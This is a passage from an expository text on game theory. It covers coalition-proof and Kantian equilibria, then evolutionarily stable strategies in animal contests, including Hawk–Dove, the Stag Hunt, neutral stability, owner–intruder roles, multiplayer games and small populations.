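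Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston fixed this in 1987 with coalition-proof equilibrium, which counts only joint deviations that would themselves be stable. Their definition builds up from smaller groups to larger ones. A single player's strategy is coalition-proof if it is a best choice. In a larger game, a profile is self-enforcing if every smaller group's part of it is coalition-proof in the game that group faces when the others keep their strategies. A self-enforcing profile is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile is better for all the players. With two players, a profile is coalition-proof if it is a Nash equilibrium and no other Nash equilibrium is better for both.

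Mutual defection and the stag equilibrium pass this test, but the hare equilibrium fails because both hunters prefer the stag. This result assumes that the hunters trust each other to switch, which Aumann's argument about promises and the Manchester experiment both give reasons to doubt. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a more extreme case, in which two players get 10 each at one equilibrium and 1 each at another. They concede that the worse equilibrium is unintuitive but maintain that it is self-enforcing. On this view, a group's preference matters for choosing among equilibria but does not affect whether a given one is self-enforcing.

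Coalition-proof equilibria can also fail to exist once there are three players. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each name one of the others as a partner, and two people who name each other become partners. Ann gets 2 with Ben and 1 with Cat, Ben gets 2 with Cat and 1 with Ann, and Cat gets 2 with Ann and 1 with Ben. Anyone left alone gets 0. If Ann and Ben are partners, Ben and Cat can both gain by pairing up, and neither would then want to back out. But once they are partners, Cat and Ann can both gain by pairing up, and after that Ann and Ben can. The game's one fully mixed equilibrium gives each player 2/3, but any two players could get at least 1 each by naming each other.

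### If everyone did the same

The economist John Roemer has a different way of dropping the assumption that the others stay put. A player considering a change asks whether they would be better off if everyone made the same change. In a symmetric game, Roemer's simple Kantian equilibrium is the strategy x that each player would most like everyone to use, which is the one with the highest u(x, x). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both suspects cooperate with probability x, each has an expected payoff of 1 + x, which is highest when they cooperate for certain. In the Stag Hunt, the equilibrium is for everyone to hunt the stag.

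When the players differ, Roemer compares proportional changes. A profile of quantities or efforts is a Kantian equilibrium if no player would prefer that all of them be multiplied by the same factor. For Cournot's proprietors, 4 each is not a Kantian equilibrium, because both would prefer all sales to be cut by a quarter. At 3 each, multiplying by r would give each of them 36r − 18r², which is highest at r = 1, so neither wants all sales to be scaled up or down.

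At a Kantian equilibrium, no player can be made better off without making another worse off. Suppose instead that some other pair of quantities were better for one proprietor and no worse for the other. Take the proprietor whose own quantity would rise the least, or fall the most, in proportion, and scale both present quantities by that proportion. He would then sell what he sells in the better pair, and his rival would sell no more than in that pair, so he would do at least as well as he does there. If the two proportions differ, he would strictly prefer the scaling to the equilibrium. If they are equal, the scaling produces the better pair itself, which at least one proprietor strictly prefers. Either case contradicts the assumption that the proprietors were at a Kantian equilibrium. The argument works in any game where more effort by one player always hurts the others, and a mirror image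 of it works where more effort always helps. The result does not cover the proprietors' customers, who pay 6 instead of 4, because they are not players.

The argument for holding the other players' strategies fixed is that each player controls only her own. If Ann votes, throws away a can or confesses, that does not cause the others to do the same. In a Kantian profile, each suspect stays silent even though he would gain 1 by confessing, and a suspect who reasons this way gets 0 if his partner confesses.

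Roemer claims that people sometimes cooperate because they ask this question, much as parents ask children what would happen if everyone dropped litter. He does not suppose that one person's choice causes another's, and he leaves the players as selfish as before. A defender of Nash's concept could describe the same behaviour by adding guilt to the payoffs. Roemer's approach has the advantage of not needing new payoffs for each act of cooperation. But unlike the deviation inequality, it requires a definition of "the same change" for different players. Cutting sales by a tenth and cutting them by one unit are different rules, and for unequal players they can lead to different results. In Example 5, where one player chooses between a and b and the other between α and β, it is not clear what the same change would be.

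It also covers a lone player who does not follow the rule. In Hawk–Dove, two animals that both fight with probability h each expect a payoff of 1 − 2h², so the Kantian answer is never to fight. A single hawk among such doves gets 2 from every meeting, while the doves get 1 from one another and 0 from the hawk.

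## Evolutionarily stable strategies and their relation to Nash equilibrium

Fights within a species seldom cause serious injury. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, describe male snakes that wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer that crash antlers together but hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backward that two males must kneel to fight with them. Such limited fighting is puzzling because a single hawk among doves wins every contest it enters. If winners leave more offspring, and offspring fight the way their parents did, hawks should spread until every animal fights as dangerously as it can.

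Biologists such as Julian Huxley had explained this restraint by the good of the species, which would suffer if fights injured many of its members. But a mutant that fights harder may still leave more offspring than its neighbours, even if this harms the species. Maynard Smith and Price accepted that selection between groups might sometimes matter, but doubted that it alone could explain so much restraint. They asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal.

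The idea came from George Price, an American scientist who submitted a long paper on retaliation in animal fights to *Nature* in 1970. According to Sigmund's *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2005), the British biologist John Maynard Smith saw its merits but could not recommend it at that length. He then spent three months in Chicago working out a formal definition of stability. When he wrote up the work and wanted to cite Price, he found that Price had never published the idea and had moved on to something else, so the two wrote a joint paper.

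### Simulated contests

In their computer model, two animals take turns. At each turn an animal can use a conventional tactic, which is unlikely to injure the opponent, or a dangerous one, or it can retreat and lose. A seriously injured animal always retreats. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

- Mouse uses only conventional tactics and retreats at once if the opponent uses a dangerous one.
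- Hawk uses dangerous tactics until it is seriously injured or the opponent retreats.
- Bully attacks dangerously if it moves first or meets a conventional reply, but backs down to conventional tactics if the opponent fights back, and retreats if the opponent does so again.
- Retaliator uses conventional tactics but answers a dangerous attack with another.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator, except that it occasionally tries a dangerous tactic. It continues if the opponent doesn't hit back and stops if the opponent does.

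A win added 60 to an animal's payoff, and a serious injury subtracted 100. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing a serious injury and otherwise left a scratch, which subtracted 2. Animals that avoided serious injury also received up to 20 for the time and energy saved in a short contest. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. The table shows the average payoff to the strategy in each row.

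| | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator | Mouse | Bully | Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 29.0 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 57.1 | −22.3 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 26.9 | 21.9 | 56.7 | 59.4 | −20.1 |
| Mouse | 29.0 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Bully | 11.9 | 11.2 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 4.9 |
| Hawk | −18.1 | −18.9 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −19.5 |

When nearly every animal uses the same strategy, nearly every opponent does too, so only the payoffs in that strategy's column matter. In a population of Hawks, the Hawks injure one another and average −19.5, while a rare Mouse averages 19.5 by running away. Hawks and Bullies do better than Mice in a population of Mice, and Hawks do better than Bullies in a population of Bullies. In a population of Retaliators, no strategy averages more than the Retaliators' own 29.0. Prober-Retaliators come close to this, since in a population of them only Retaliators do better,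 averaging 23.1 to the Prober-Retaliators' 21.9.

Maynard Smith and Price concluded that the population would come to consist mainly of Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators, which rarely fight dangerously. Hawks do badly because their opponents hit back, and an animal that retreats uninjured loses little because it will have other chances to mate. But if a single dangerous move caused serious injury 90% of the time, the animal that struck first would usually win, and Hawk would be stable. Hawk would also win if retreating were as harmful as an injury, as it might be in a species whose males fight only once for a mate. The simulation therefore showed that selection among individuals can produce restraint under some conditions.

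### Two conditions for resisting mutants

Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once most of the population uses it, no rare mutant strategy has higher reproductive success. To make this precise, suppose that members of a large population meet at random in pairs to play a symmetric game whose payoffs measure reproductive success. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) considered this common scale an advantage over games between people, where it is hard to compare a financial reward with an injury.

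Nearly everyone plays x, which may be pure or mixed, and a small share ε of mutants plays y. Each animal meets an x-player with probability 1 − ε and a mutant with probability ε. The x-players do better than the mutants if

(1 − ε)u(x, x) + εu(x, y) > (1 − ε)u(y, x) + εu(y, y).

The strategy x is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy y, this inequality holds whenever ε is positive and small enough. Moving everything to one side gives

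(1 − ε)[u(x, x) − u(y, x)] + ε[u(x, y) − u(y, y)] > 0.

When ε is tiny, the first bracket decides the sign unless it is zero. If it is positive, the mutants do worse, and if it is negative, they do better. If it is zero, the second bracket must be positive. So x is an ESS exactly when two conditions hold for every y other than x:

1. u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x).
2. If u(x, x) = u(y, x), then u(x, y) > u(y, y).

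The first condition is the deviation inequality for the profile (x, x). It means that x is a best reply to itself, so both players using x is a Nash equilibrium. The second condition breaks the ties that this inequality allows. A deviator in Nash's definition faces the same opponents as before, but mutants sometimes meet each other. These meetings are rare, so they matter only when mutants and x-players do equally well against x.

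In the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein recalled that Maynard Smith and Price did not at first know they had rediscovered Nash's condition. Maynard Smith owned Luce and Raiffa's textbook, but Sigmund reports that he did not know the large literature on Nash equilibrium. Hammerstein, a doctoral student he shared with Selten, later helped him with the theory. Textbooks did not mention Nash's mass-action interpretation, which would have been natural to a biologist. Earlier biologists had started from a different part of game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* credits Richard Lewontin with the first explicit application to evolution, in 1961. Lewontin imagined a species playing against nature and choosing the strategy with the best worst case, as von Neumann's cautious player would.

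Maynard Smith and Price had a biological reason for the second condition. Selection does not remove a mutant that does as well as everyone else, so its share can grow by genetic drift, the random change from one generation to the next. Mutants may then meet one another often enough for those meetings to affect their fitness.

Maynard Smith and Price's simulation contains such a tie. Retaliators and Mice never fight dangerously among themselves, so all four payoffs between them are 29.0, and Retaliator fails the second condition against Mouse. The paper nevertheless listed Retaliator as an ESS, because no other strategy did better against it. If the share of Mice in a population of Retaliators drifts up to m, a rare Prober-Retaliator, which gains from opponents that never hit back, averages 26.9(1 − m) + 56.7m. This exceeds 29.0 once m is above about 7%. Maynard Smith and Price gave the same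 threshold for Prober-Retaliators to replace Retaliators as the main type. They added that a real population always contains some young, old, sick or injured animals that behave like Mice.

The definition also assumes that offspring behave like their parents, which is not quite true of sexual species, where each offspring combines genes from two parents. Hammerstein and Selten studied a standard model in which two genes affect behaviour. They compared the population to a streetcar that may wait a long time at a temporary stop until a new mutation moves it on. Behaviour need not be a Nash equilibrium at a temporary stop, but it must be one at the terminal stop, where no further mutation can change how often each behaviour occurs. If all the animals behave alike, a state is a terminal stop exactly when their strategy is an ESS.

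### Strict equilibria, stable strategies and Nash equilibria

If (x, x) is a strict equilibrium, every other strategy y earns less against x than x does. The first bracket is then always positive, so x is an ESS. For this reason, defecting is an ESS in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both stag and hare are ESSs in the Stag Hunt. Every ESS satisfies the first condition and therefore gives a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Games with two pure strategies show that an ESS need not give a strict equilibrium, and that a symmetric Nash equilibrium need not give an ESS.

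In such a game, let a be what a player loses by deviating alone when both use the first strategy, and let b be the corresponding loss when both use the second. Either number can be negative, in which case the deviator gains. Write a mixed strategy as the probability it puts on the first pure strategy. Against an opponent who plays y, the first pure strategy yields ay − b(1 − y) more than the second. If there is a mixed equilibrium x, this difference is zero at y = x, so it can be written as (a + b)(y − x). Since x uses the first strategy more often than y does by x − y,

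u(x, y) − u(y, y) = (x − y)(a + b)(y − x) = −(a + b)(x − y)².

In Hawk–Dove, a and b are both −1, and the mixed equilibrium strategy x is to play hawk half the time. By the indifference rule, every mutant does as well against x as x does, so (x, x) is not a strict equilibrium. But the formula gives 2(½ − y)², which is positive for every mutant, so x does better against any mutant than the mutant does against itself. Half hawk is therefore an ESS. Mutants that play hawk more than half the time make fights more common, which favours backing off, and x backs off more often than they do. Mutants that play hawk less than half the time make fights rarer, which favours playing hawk, and x does so more often than they do.

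In the Stag Hunt, a is 1 and b is 7, and the mixed equilibrium puts probability 7/8 on the stag. The formula now gives −8(7/8 − y)², so every mutant does better against itself than x does against it, and the mixture is a Nash equilibrium but not an ESS. For example, hunters who always go for the stag get 9 against one another, while x gets 8.875 against them.

Tests of robustness to mistakes do not separate these two mixed equilibria. As Weibull (2012) points out in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game is perfect and even proper. In the simpler coordination game that Du (2026) uses in *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, two players get 2 each if they match and 1 each if they don't. Both pure strategies are ESSs, but the half-and-half mixture is not. This agrees with Roger Myerson's suggestion that only the pure equilibria seem sustainable among people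 who know the game from their own culture.

The formula also shows that every game with two pure strategies has an ESS, unless a player's own choice never affects their payoff. If a or b is positive, the corresponding pure strategy is strict and so is an ESS. If both are negative, the mixture is an ESS. If one is zero and the other negative, the pure strategy corresponding to the zero is an ESS, because the two strategies do equally well against it and it does better against the other strategy than that strategy does against itself. John Haigh proved this result in an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper.

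In Hawk–Dove with a prize worth V and a loss of C from injury, hawk is an ESS if V is at least C. Otherwise the ESS is to play hawk with probability V/C, so the animals fight less often as the loss from injury grows relative to the prize. Weibull gives an economic version, in which two partners in a small business each work or shirk. Both get 3 if both work and −1 if both shirk. If only one works, the shirker gets 4 and the worker 0. The ESS is to work with probability 1/2.

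A pure Nash equilibrium can also fail the second condition. Ganzfried (2026), in *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium*, illustrates this with payoffs equivalent to Example 6 of Nash's 1951 paper, where players get 1 if both choose a and 0 otherwise. Everyone choosing b is an equilibrium, but b is not an ESS, because mutants who choose a get 1 when they meet each other, while b-players always get 0.

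A mixed ESS can describe two different populations. In Hawk–Dove, every animal might fight half the time, or half the animals might always fight while the other half never do. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, show that the ESS test fits the first case better, because it compares the average success of a mutant group with that of everyone else. If the group consists of several pure types, their success may differ, so the group's composition can change even while its average is high. Some mixed states that fail the ESS test therefore still recover from disturbances under the replicator dynamics.

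### Nearby strategies and invasion barriers

An equivalent definition needs only one inequality. A strategy x is an ESS exactly when

u(x, y) > u(y, y) for every y other than x that is close enough to x.

To see why, let w = (1 − ε)x + εy be the average strategy in the population after mutants playing y have arrived. The x-players do better than the mutants when u(x, w) > u(y, w). Since u(w, w) is a weighted average of u(x, w) and u(y, w), this is the same as u(x, w) > u(w, w). When ε is small, w is close to x, so if this inequality holds for every other strategy w near x, then x resists every mutant that is rare enough. Conversely, every other strategy near x is such a w for some mutant y, which can be found by extending the line from x through w to the edge of the set of mixed strategies.

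Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) add in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that if an ESS uses every pure strategy, the inequality holds for all other strategies, not just nearby ones. One example is the ESS in Hawk–Dove that plays hawk half the time. According to Cressman and Apaloo (2016) in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the one-inequality form is more useful for extending the ESS concept to other kinds of game.

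The second half of this argument also needs a single positive limit on ε that works against all mutants. The definition allows this limit, called the invasion barrier, to differ between mutants. If some mutants had barriers arbitrarily close to zero, there might be strategies very near x that x could not beat. In a game with finitely many pure strategies, every ESS has a single positive barrier against all mutants.

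In the Stag Hunt, a population of stag hunters resists mutants who always take a hare as long as they make up less than 1/8 of the population. Mutants who take a hare only half the time could make up as much as 1/4, so 1/8 is a uniform barrier that works against every mutant. A population of hare hunters has a barrier of 7/8. The hare equilibrium is also risk-dominant, and in any symmetric game with two pure strategies where both are strict equilibria, the risk-dominant strategy has the higher barrier. Weibull explains that a uniform barrier matters in practice because a single mutant in a population of N animals already makes up a share of 1/N. If barriers could be arbitrarily small, no population size would make x safe from every possible lone mutant.

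The barrier does not protect an ESS against every combination of mutants arriving together, because a mutant that would fail alone can do better than the original animals for a while when another mutant is present. In Hawk–Dove, suppose a population playing half hawk receives a share ε of pure hawks and a share 2ε of pure doves. Hawk then makes up ½ − ε/2 of the population's play, so hawk yields ε more than dove. The hawk mutants do better than the original animals by ε/2, and the dove mutants do worse by the same amount. Because the doves are twice as numerous, the mutants as a group still do worse on average, as the definition requires.

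### How many stable strategies a game can have

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies that it uses with positive probability. D. T. Bishop and Chris Cannings showed that the support of one ESS cannot contain the support of another. Suppose x is an ESS and y is a different strategy that uses only pure strategies in the support of x. By the indifference rule, those pure strategies all yield the same payoff against x, so y does as well against x as x does. The second ESS condition then gives u(x, y) > u(y, y), so y is not a best reply to itself. Thus y is not a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and therefore not an ESS.

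This rule settles many cases without calculation. In Hawk–Dove, half hawk is an ESS that uses both strategies, so neither hawk nor dove alone can be an ESS. In the Stag Hunt, stag is an ESS, so no mixture that includes stag can be one. An ESS that uses every pure strategy is the only ESS of its game. A game can have no more ESSs than possible supports, so the number is finite, whereas a game can have infinitely many Nash equilibria. With three pure strategies there are seven possible supports, and at most three of them can belong to ESSs in the same game.

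### Neutral stability

In Rock–Paper–Scissors, the only equilibrium is x, the equal mixture of the three moves. Every mutant y does as well against x as x does, so x is an ESS only if it meets the second condition, u(x, y) > u(y, y). But x has an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent, and every strategy has an expected payoff of 0 against itself, because one copy's win is the other's loss. The two payoffs are therefore equal, and x is not an ESS. Since every ESS is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, Rock–Paper–Scissors has no ESS.

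Yet no mutant does better than x either. A strategy is neutrally stable if mutants that are rare enough never do better than it, even if some do equally well. This definition replaces the strict inequality in the second condition with u(x, y) ≥ u(y, y). The equal mixture in Rock–Paper–Scissors is neutrally stable, and so is Retaliator in the 1973 simulation. Because Retaliator is not evolutionarily stable, the number of Mice can drift upwards.

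A small change to the game shows that Rock–Paper–Scissors lies exactly on the border. Suppose that a draw gives each player d instead of 0, where d is between −1 and 1. The equal mixture x is still an equilibrium, and

u(x, y) − u(y, y) = −d Σ_i (y_i − 1/3)².

If the payoff d from a draw is negative, x is an ESS, because a mutant that favours one move draws against itself more often than x draws against it. If d is positive, however small, every mutant does better against itself than x does against it, so x is not even neutrally stable. The game then has no neutrally stable strategy, since x is still its only symmetric equilibrium.

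Every strict equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, every ESS is neutrally stable, and every neutrally stable strategy gives a Nash equilibrium. Each row of this table except the first shows a case where one of these implications does not hold in reverse.

| Strategy used by both players | Strict | Evolutionarily stable | Neutrally stable | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
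| Half hawk in Hawk–Dove | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal mixture in Rock–Paper–Scissors | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stag with probability 7/8 in the Stag Hunt | No | No | No | Yes |

Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, note that many games of interest to economists have only neutrally stable strategies. This is often true of repeated games. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for a random number of rounds, but according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Evolutionarily stable strategy*, neither tit-for-tat nor any of its well-known relatives is an ESS. A mutant that always cooperates behaves exactly like tit-for-tat when the two meet, so all their payoffs are equal. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become more common by drift among tit-for-tat players, as Mice do among Retaliators, and a defector can then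 exploit them.

Another way to weaken the definition is to restrict the mutants. Biological mutations have no purpose, but in an economy a "mutant" may be a person or firm that deliberately tries something new. In 1992 the economist Jeroen Swinkels proposed considering only newcomers whose strategy is a best reply to the population after they enter. The equal mixture x in Rock–Paper–Scissors passes this test. Every move does equally well against x, so a newcomer's strategy is a best reply to the new population only if it is a best reply to itself, and x is the only such strategy. For example, if a few people switched to rock, paper would become the best move, so nobody who foresaw this would switch.

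### Evolutionary stability and careful play

An ESS also satisfies the requirements that game theorists devised to account for mistakes by rational players. It cannot be weakly dominated. If some y did at least as well as x against every opponent, it would do so against both x and y, and x would violate one of the two conditions for an ESS. Because the game has only two players, an ESS therefore gives a perfect equilibrium. Van Damme proved the stronger result that it gives a proper equilibrium.

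It is surprising that every ESS gives a proper equilibrium, because the definition of an ESS does not involve mistakes and the animals do not reason at all. But not every proper equilibrium gives an ESS. The equal mixture in Rock–Paper–Scissors is proper because every move yields the same payoff against it, so no mistake is worse than another, but it is not an ESS. The same is true of the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt.

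### Existence, uniqueness and average payoffs

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, but Rock–Paper–Scissors shows that an ESS need not exist. Haigh constructed another three-strategy game with no ESS, without relying on the exact ties in Rock–Paper–Scissors. The row strategy gets these payoffs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

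Strategy 2 can invade a population of 1s, 3 can invade a population of 2s, and 1 can invade a population of 3s. The only symmetric equilibrium mixes strategies 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 11:17:9. This mixture gets about 2.2 against strategy 3, while strategy 3 gets 3 against itself, so it is not an ESS either. Maynard Smith reports a computer simulation in which a population playing a game of this kind cycled without ever settling down.

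In 1974 Maynard Smith said that every game he and his colleagues had thought of as a model of a real biological process had at least one ESS. Biologists later found that male side-blotched lizards compete in a game with the structure of Rock–Paper–Scissors.

Deciding whether a game has an ESS is probably harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. A computer must search for a strategy x and check that it resists every possible mutant y. Ganzfried reports that this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᴾ is strictly larger than NP. Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is trivial, because the answer is always yes.

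A game can have more than one ESS. In the stag hunt, stag and hare are both ESSs, and which one a population adopts depends on how many hunters start with each. Evolutionary stability therefore does not solve Harsanyi and Selten's problem of choosing between strict equilibria, although comparing invasion barriers shows which one is harder to dislodge.

An ESS does not necessarily give the population a high average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ESS is to defect, which gives each player 1, although cooperators would get 2 each. In Hawk–Dove, the ESS is to play hawk half the time, which averages ½, although a population of doves would average 1. In what Hofbauer and Sigmund call partnership games, where the two players always receive the same payoff, a strategy is an ESS exactly when every small change from it lowers the population's average payoff. Another strategy may still give a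 higher average. If two players get 2 each for matching on one strategy, 1 each for matching on another and 0 otherwise, both strategies are ESSs, but a population at the second averages half as much as it could.

The second half of the 1973 paper describes a more extreme case, the war of attrition. Two animals that cannot injure each other compete for a prize worth v by displaying, and the one that gives up first loses. Each animal chooses only how long to persist, and displaying reduces its payoff by 1 per unit of time. No fixed time is an ESS, because if all the animals persisted for the same time m, a mutant that persisted slightly longer would win every contest.

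The ESS is a mixed strategy in which the probability density of persisting for time t is (1/v)e^(−t/v). An animal following it is equally likely to give up at every moment, however long it has already displayed, and is prepared to persist for an average time of v. Against such an opponent, every persistence time has the same expected payoff. Maynard Smith checked the second condition against mutants with a fixed time m. The ESS does better against such a mutant than the mutant does against itself. The difference is 2ve^(−m/v) − 3v/2 + m, which is always at least about 0.19v.

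The expected payoff at this ESS is zero. A contest ends when the less persistent animal gives up, by which time each animal has spent time and energy worth v/2 on average, and each has an even chance of winning v. Together they spend as much as the prize is worth, but Maynard Smith explained that this does not mean the population would starve. The value v is the difference between winning and losing, such as the effort of finding another piece of food, rather than the full value of the food. The animals would all do better if they displayed for only a very short random time, but selection on individuals would not maintain this behavior, because any mutant that persisted longer would win.

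## Evolutionary stability with roles, groups, finite populations and continuous traits

The ESS conditions assume that animals meet in pairs, that the two have no distinct roles, that the population is so large that no single animal has a noticeable effect on it, and that offspring behave exactly as their parents did. Few real contests meet all these assumptions. *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games* (Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund, 1989) reports a rough census of the references in Maynard Smith's 1982 book. Most of the conflicts that biologists had studied seemed to be between unlike opponents, such as owner and intruder, parent and offspring, or male and female.

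### Owners and intruders

Suppose two animals contest a territory that one of them already holds, and each animal is the owner in half of its contests. A conditional strategy (x, y) means playing x as an owner and y as an intruder. Let u₁ be the owner's payoff and u₂ the intruder's, with the owner's strategy written first in both. In a population of (x, y), an animal that plays (x′, y′) gets

½u₁(x′, y) + ½u₂(x, y′).

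Since any animal may be in either role, the game is symmetric again and the ESS conditions apply unchanged. Selten (1980), in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, proved that an ESS must then be a pure strategy. The ESSs are exactly the strict equilibria.

A strict equilibrium is always an ESS. For the converse, suppose (x, y) is an ESS, but some other strategy y′ does as well as y for an intruder facing an owner who plays x. Consider a mutant that plays x as an owner and y′ as an intruder. It differs from residents only as an intruder, and the owner it then meets plays x whether or not that owner is also a mutant. The mutant therefore earns what a resident earns, however common mutants become. This violates the second ESS condition, which requires residents to do better against mutants than mutants do. The same argument applies to owners, so an ESS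 allows no ties in either role and is a strict equilibrium. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, writes out the proof in full.

This theorem rules out half hawk as an evolutionarily stable strategy when animals can be owners or intruders. In the Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury of 4, a few mutants can invade a half-hawk population by playing hawk as owners and dove as intruders, a strategy biologists call Bourgeois. Every strategy gets ½ against half hawk. When two Bourgeois animals meet, the owner gets 2 and the intruder 0, for an average of 1. A half-hawk animal facing a Bourgeois one gets 1.5 as the owner and −0.5 as the intruder, for an average of ½, so the mutants spread.

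Bourgeois is a strict equilibrium whenever the loss from injury exceeds the value of the prize, and so is the opposite strategy, in which owners give way and intruders take over. Ownership coordinates the two animals just as the coin they both watched did in the correlated equilibrium of Hawk–Dove. Shmida and Peleg showed in *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* that, when the roles themselves don't affect the payoffs, the patterns of play that ESSs can produce are exactly the strict, symmetric correlated equilibria of the game without roles.

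Maynard Smith gave the social spider *Oecobius civitas* as an example of the opposite of Bourgeois, in which the owner gives way to the intruder. A spider driven from its hole darts into a neighbour's web, the neighbour leaves for another web, and one intrusion can displace a whole series of spiders. The basic model does not explain why Bourgeois is far more common. One reason could be that roles often go with real advantages. If the stronger animal wins a fight with probability p, then at the payoffs used here the convention that the stronger animal gives way is an ESS only if p is below 2/3, and the convention that the weaker one gives way is an ESS whenever p is above 1/3.

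Alan Grafen raised a more serious objection in 1987. The model assumes that every animal is the owner in half of its contests. If reproduction depends mostly on winning contests, and some animals are always intruders, those animals gain nothing by respecting ownership. Grafen concluded that an asymmetry like ownership cannot settle important contests in an evolutionarily stable way.

Roles can also leave a game with no ESS. In an example from Richard Dawkins that Gaunersdorfer and colleagues analyse, female birds are either coy, insisting on a long courtship, or fast, and males are either faithful or philanderers who desert. Suppose a brood adds 15 to each parent's payoff, raising it subtracts 20 from the parents' combined payoff, and a long courtship subtracts 3 from each partner's payoff. The female's payoff is listed first.

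| | Faithful | Philanderer |
|---|---|---|
| Coy | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Fast | 5, 5 | −5, 15 |

Fast females do best against faithful males, philandering males do best against fast females, coy females do best against philandering males, and faithful males do best against coy females, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed, with 5/6 of females coy and 5/8 of males faithful, so by the theorem there is no ESS.

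The theorem depends on opponents always having different roles. Cressman and Apaloo describe two species that compete for space in the same two patches, where each animal suffers from crowding by both species. Contests within a species allow mutants to meet each other, which Selten's argument rules out. If crowding within each species matters enough relative to crowding between them, both species can live in both patches at an ESS.

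### Contests among three or more

In a contest of three, a rare mutant usually faces two residents, sometimes one resident and one mutant, and very rarely two mutants. Mark Broom, Chris Cannings and Geoffrey Vickers built their 1997 definition on this order. Write u(x; y, z) for the payoff of x against opponents playing y and z. Then x is an ESS if, for every other strategy y, one of these holds:

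1. u(x; x, x) > u(y; x, x).
2. Those two are equal, and u(x; x, y) > u(y; x, y).
3. Both pairs are equal, and u(x; y, y) > u(y; y, y).

With n players, the list has n conditions. An ESS still gives a symmetric Nash equilibrium, because none of the conditions would hold if a mutant did better than a resident against residents alone.

The rule that Bishop and Cannings proved for pairs does not carry over to multiplayer games. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) gives a three-player game with two pure strategies, A and B.

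| Own strategy | Both others play A | One plays A, one plays B | Both others play B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 1 | −3 | −1 |

If the others play A with probability p, the payoff of A minus that of B is

−4p² + 6p(1 − p) − 2(1 − p)² = −2(2p − 1)(3p − 1).

This difference is zero at p = 1/3 and p = 1/2, so both mixtures are symmetric equilibria with the same support. A does better between the two points, and B does better outside them. Near 1/2, the strategy that has become too rare therefore does better, so 1/2 is an ESS, whereas near 1/3 the strategy that has become too common does better, so 1/3 is not. Playing B for certain is also an ESS, even though B is in the support of the ESS at 1/2. With two players, the corresponding difference is linear in p, so it can cross zero only once.

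Ecologists meet the same contrast when they ask which species can live together. In *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games*, Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026) study networks in which species affect one another in pairs. In some of these networks, stable coexistence is impossible whatever the strength of the effects, for example when all the species help one another but each would die out alone. Every network where stable coexistence is impossible also yields a range of two-player games with no ESS that uses every strategy. Çelik and colleagues prove that suitable interactions among three or more species can always make stable coexistence possible.

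### Small populations

In a very large population, one mutant's effect on the residents' average payoff is negligible. In a small one it is not, and the economist Mark Schaffer worked out the consequences in 1988. Let N animals meet at random in pairs, with one mutant playing y and the rest playing x. The mutant never meets itself, so it gets u(y, x). Each resident meets the mutant with probability 1/(N − 1) and gets, on average,

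[(N − 2)u(x, x) + u(x, y)] / (N − 1).

In a population of N individuals, a mutation that lowers its bearer's payoff by L and the payoff of each opponent the bearer meets by H still spreads if L is less than H/(N − 1).

In Aumann's Stag Hunt, a lone hare hunter among stag hunters gets 8 instead of 9, but any stag hunter he meets gets 0 instead of 9. In a population of nine, he gets 8 while the stag hunters average 7.875. In a population of eleven, they average 8.1. Stag is a strict equilibrium of the game, but it is not evolutionarily stable in any population of fewer than ten.

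Conversely, a strategy that is not a best reply to itself can be stable. Setting the two averages equal in Hawk–Dove gives a probability of fighting of N/(2(N − 2)), which is 0.625 for ten animals. Against opponents who fight that often, a dove gets 0.375 and a hawk only 0.125, so a player who cared only about their own payoff would always back off. But a lone dove also raises the payoffs of the residents it meets, so they average 0.375 too. Two doves, or two hawks, do worse than the residents. As N grows, the probability approaches ½, where the Nash condition holds again.

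Firms that survive by outdoing their rivals are a more extreme case. If each of Cournot's two proprietors sells 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything. If one cut back to 3, his best reply, he would earn 9 but his rival would earn 18. If other firms copy whichever of the two earns more, they will sell 6 rather than the best reply of 3.

### Traits that vary by degrees

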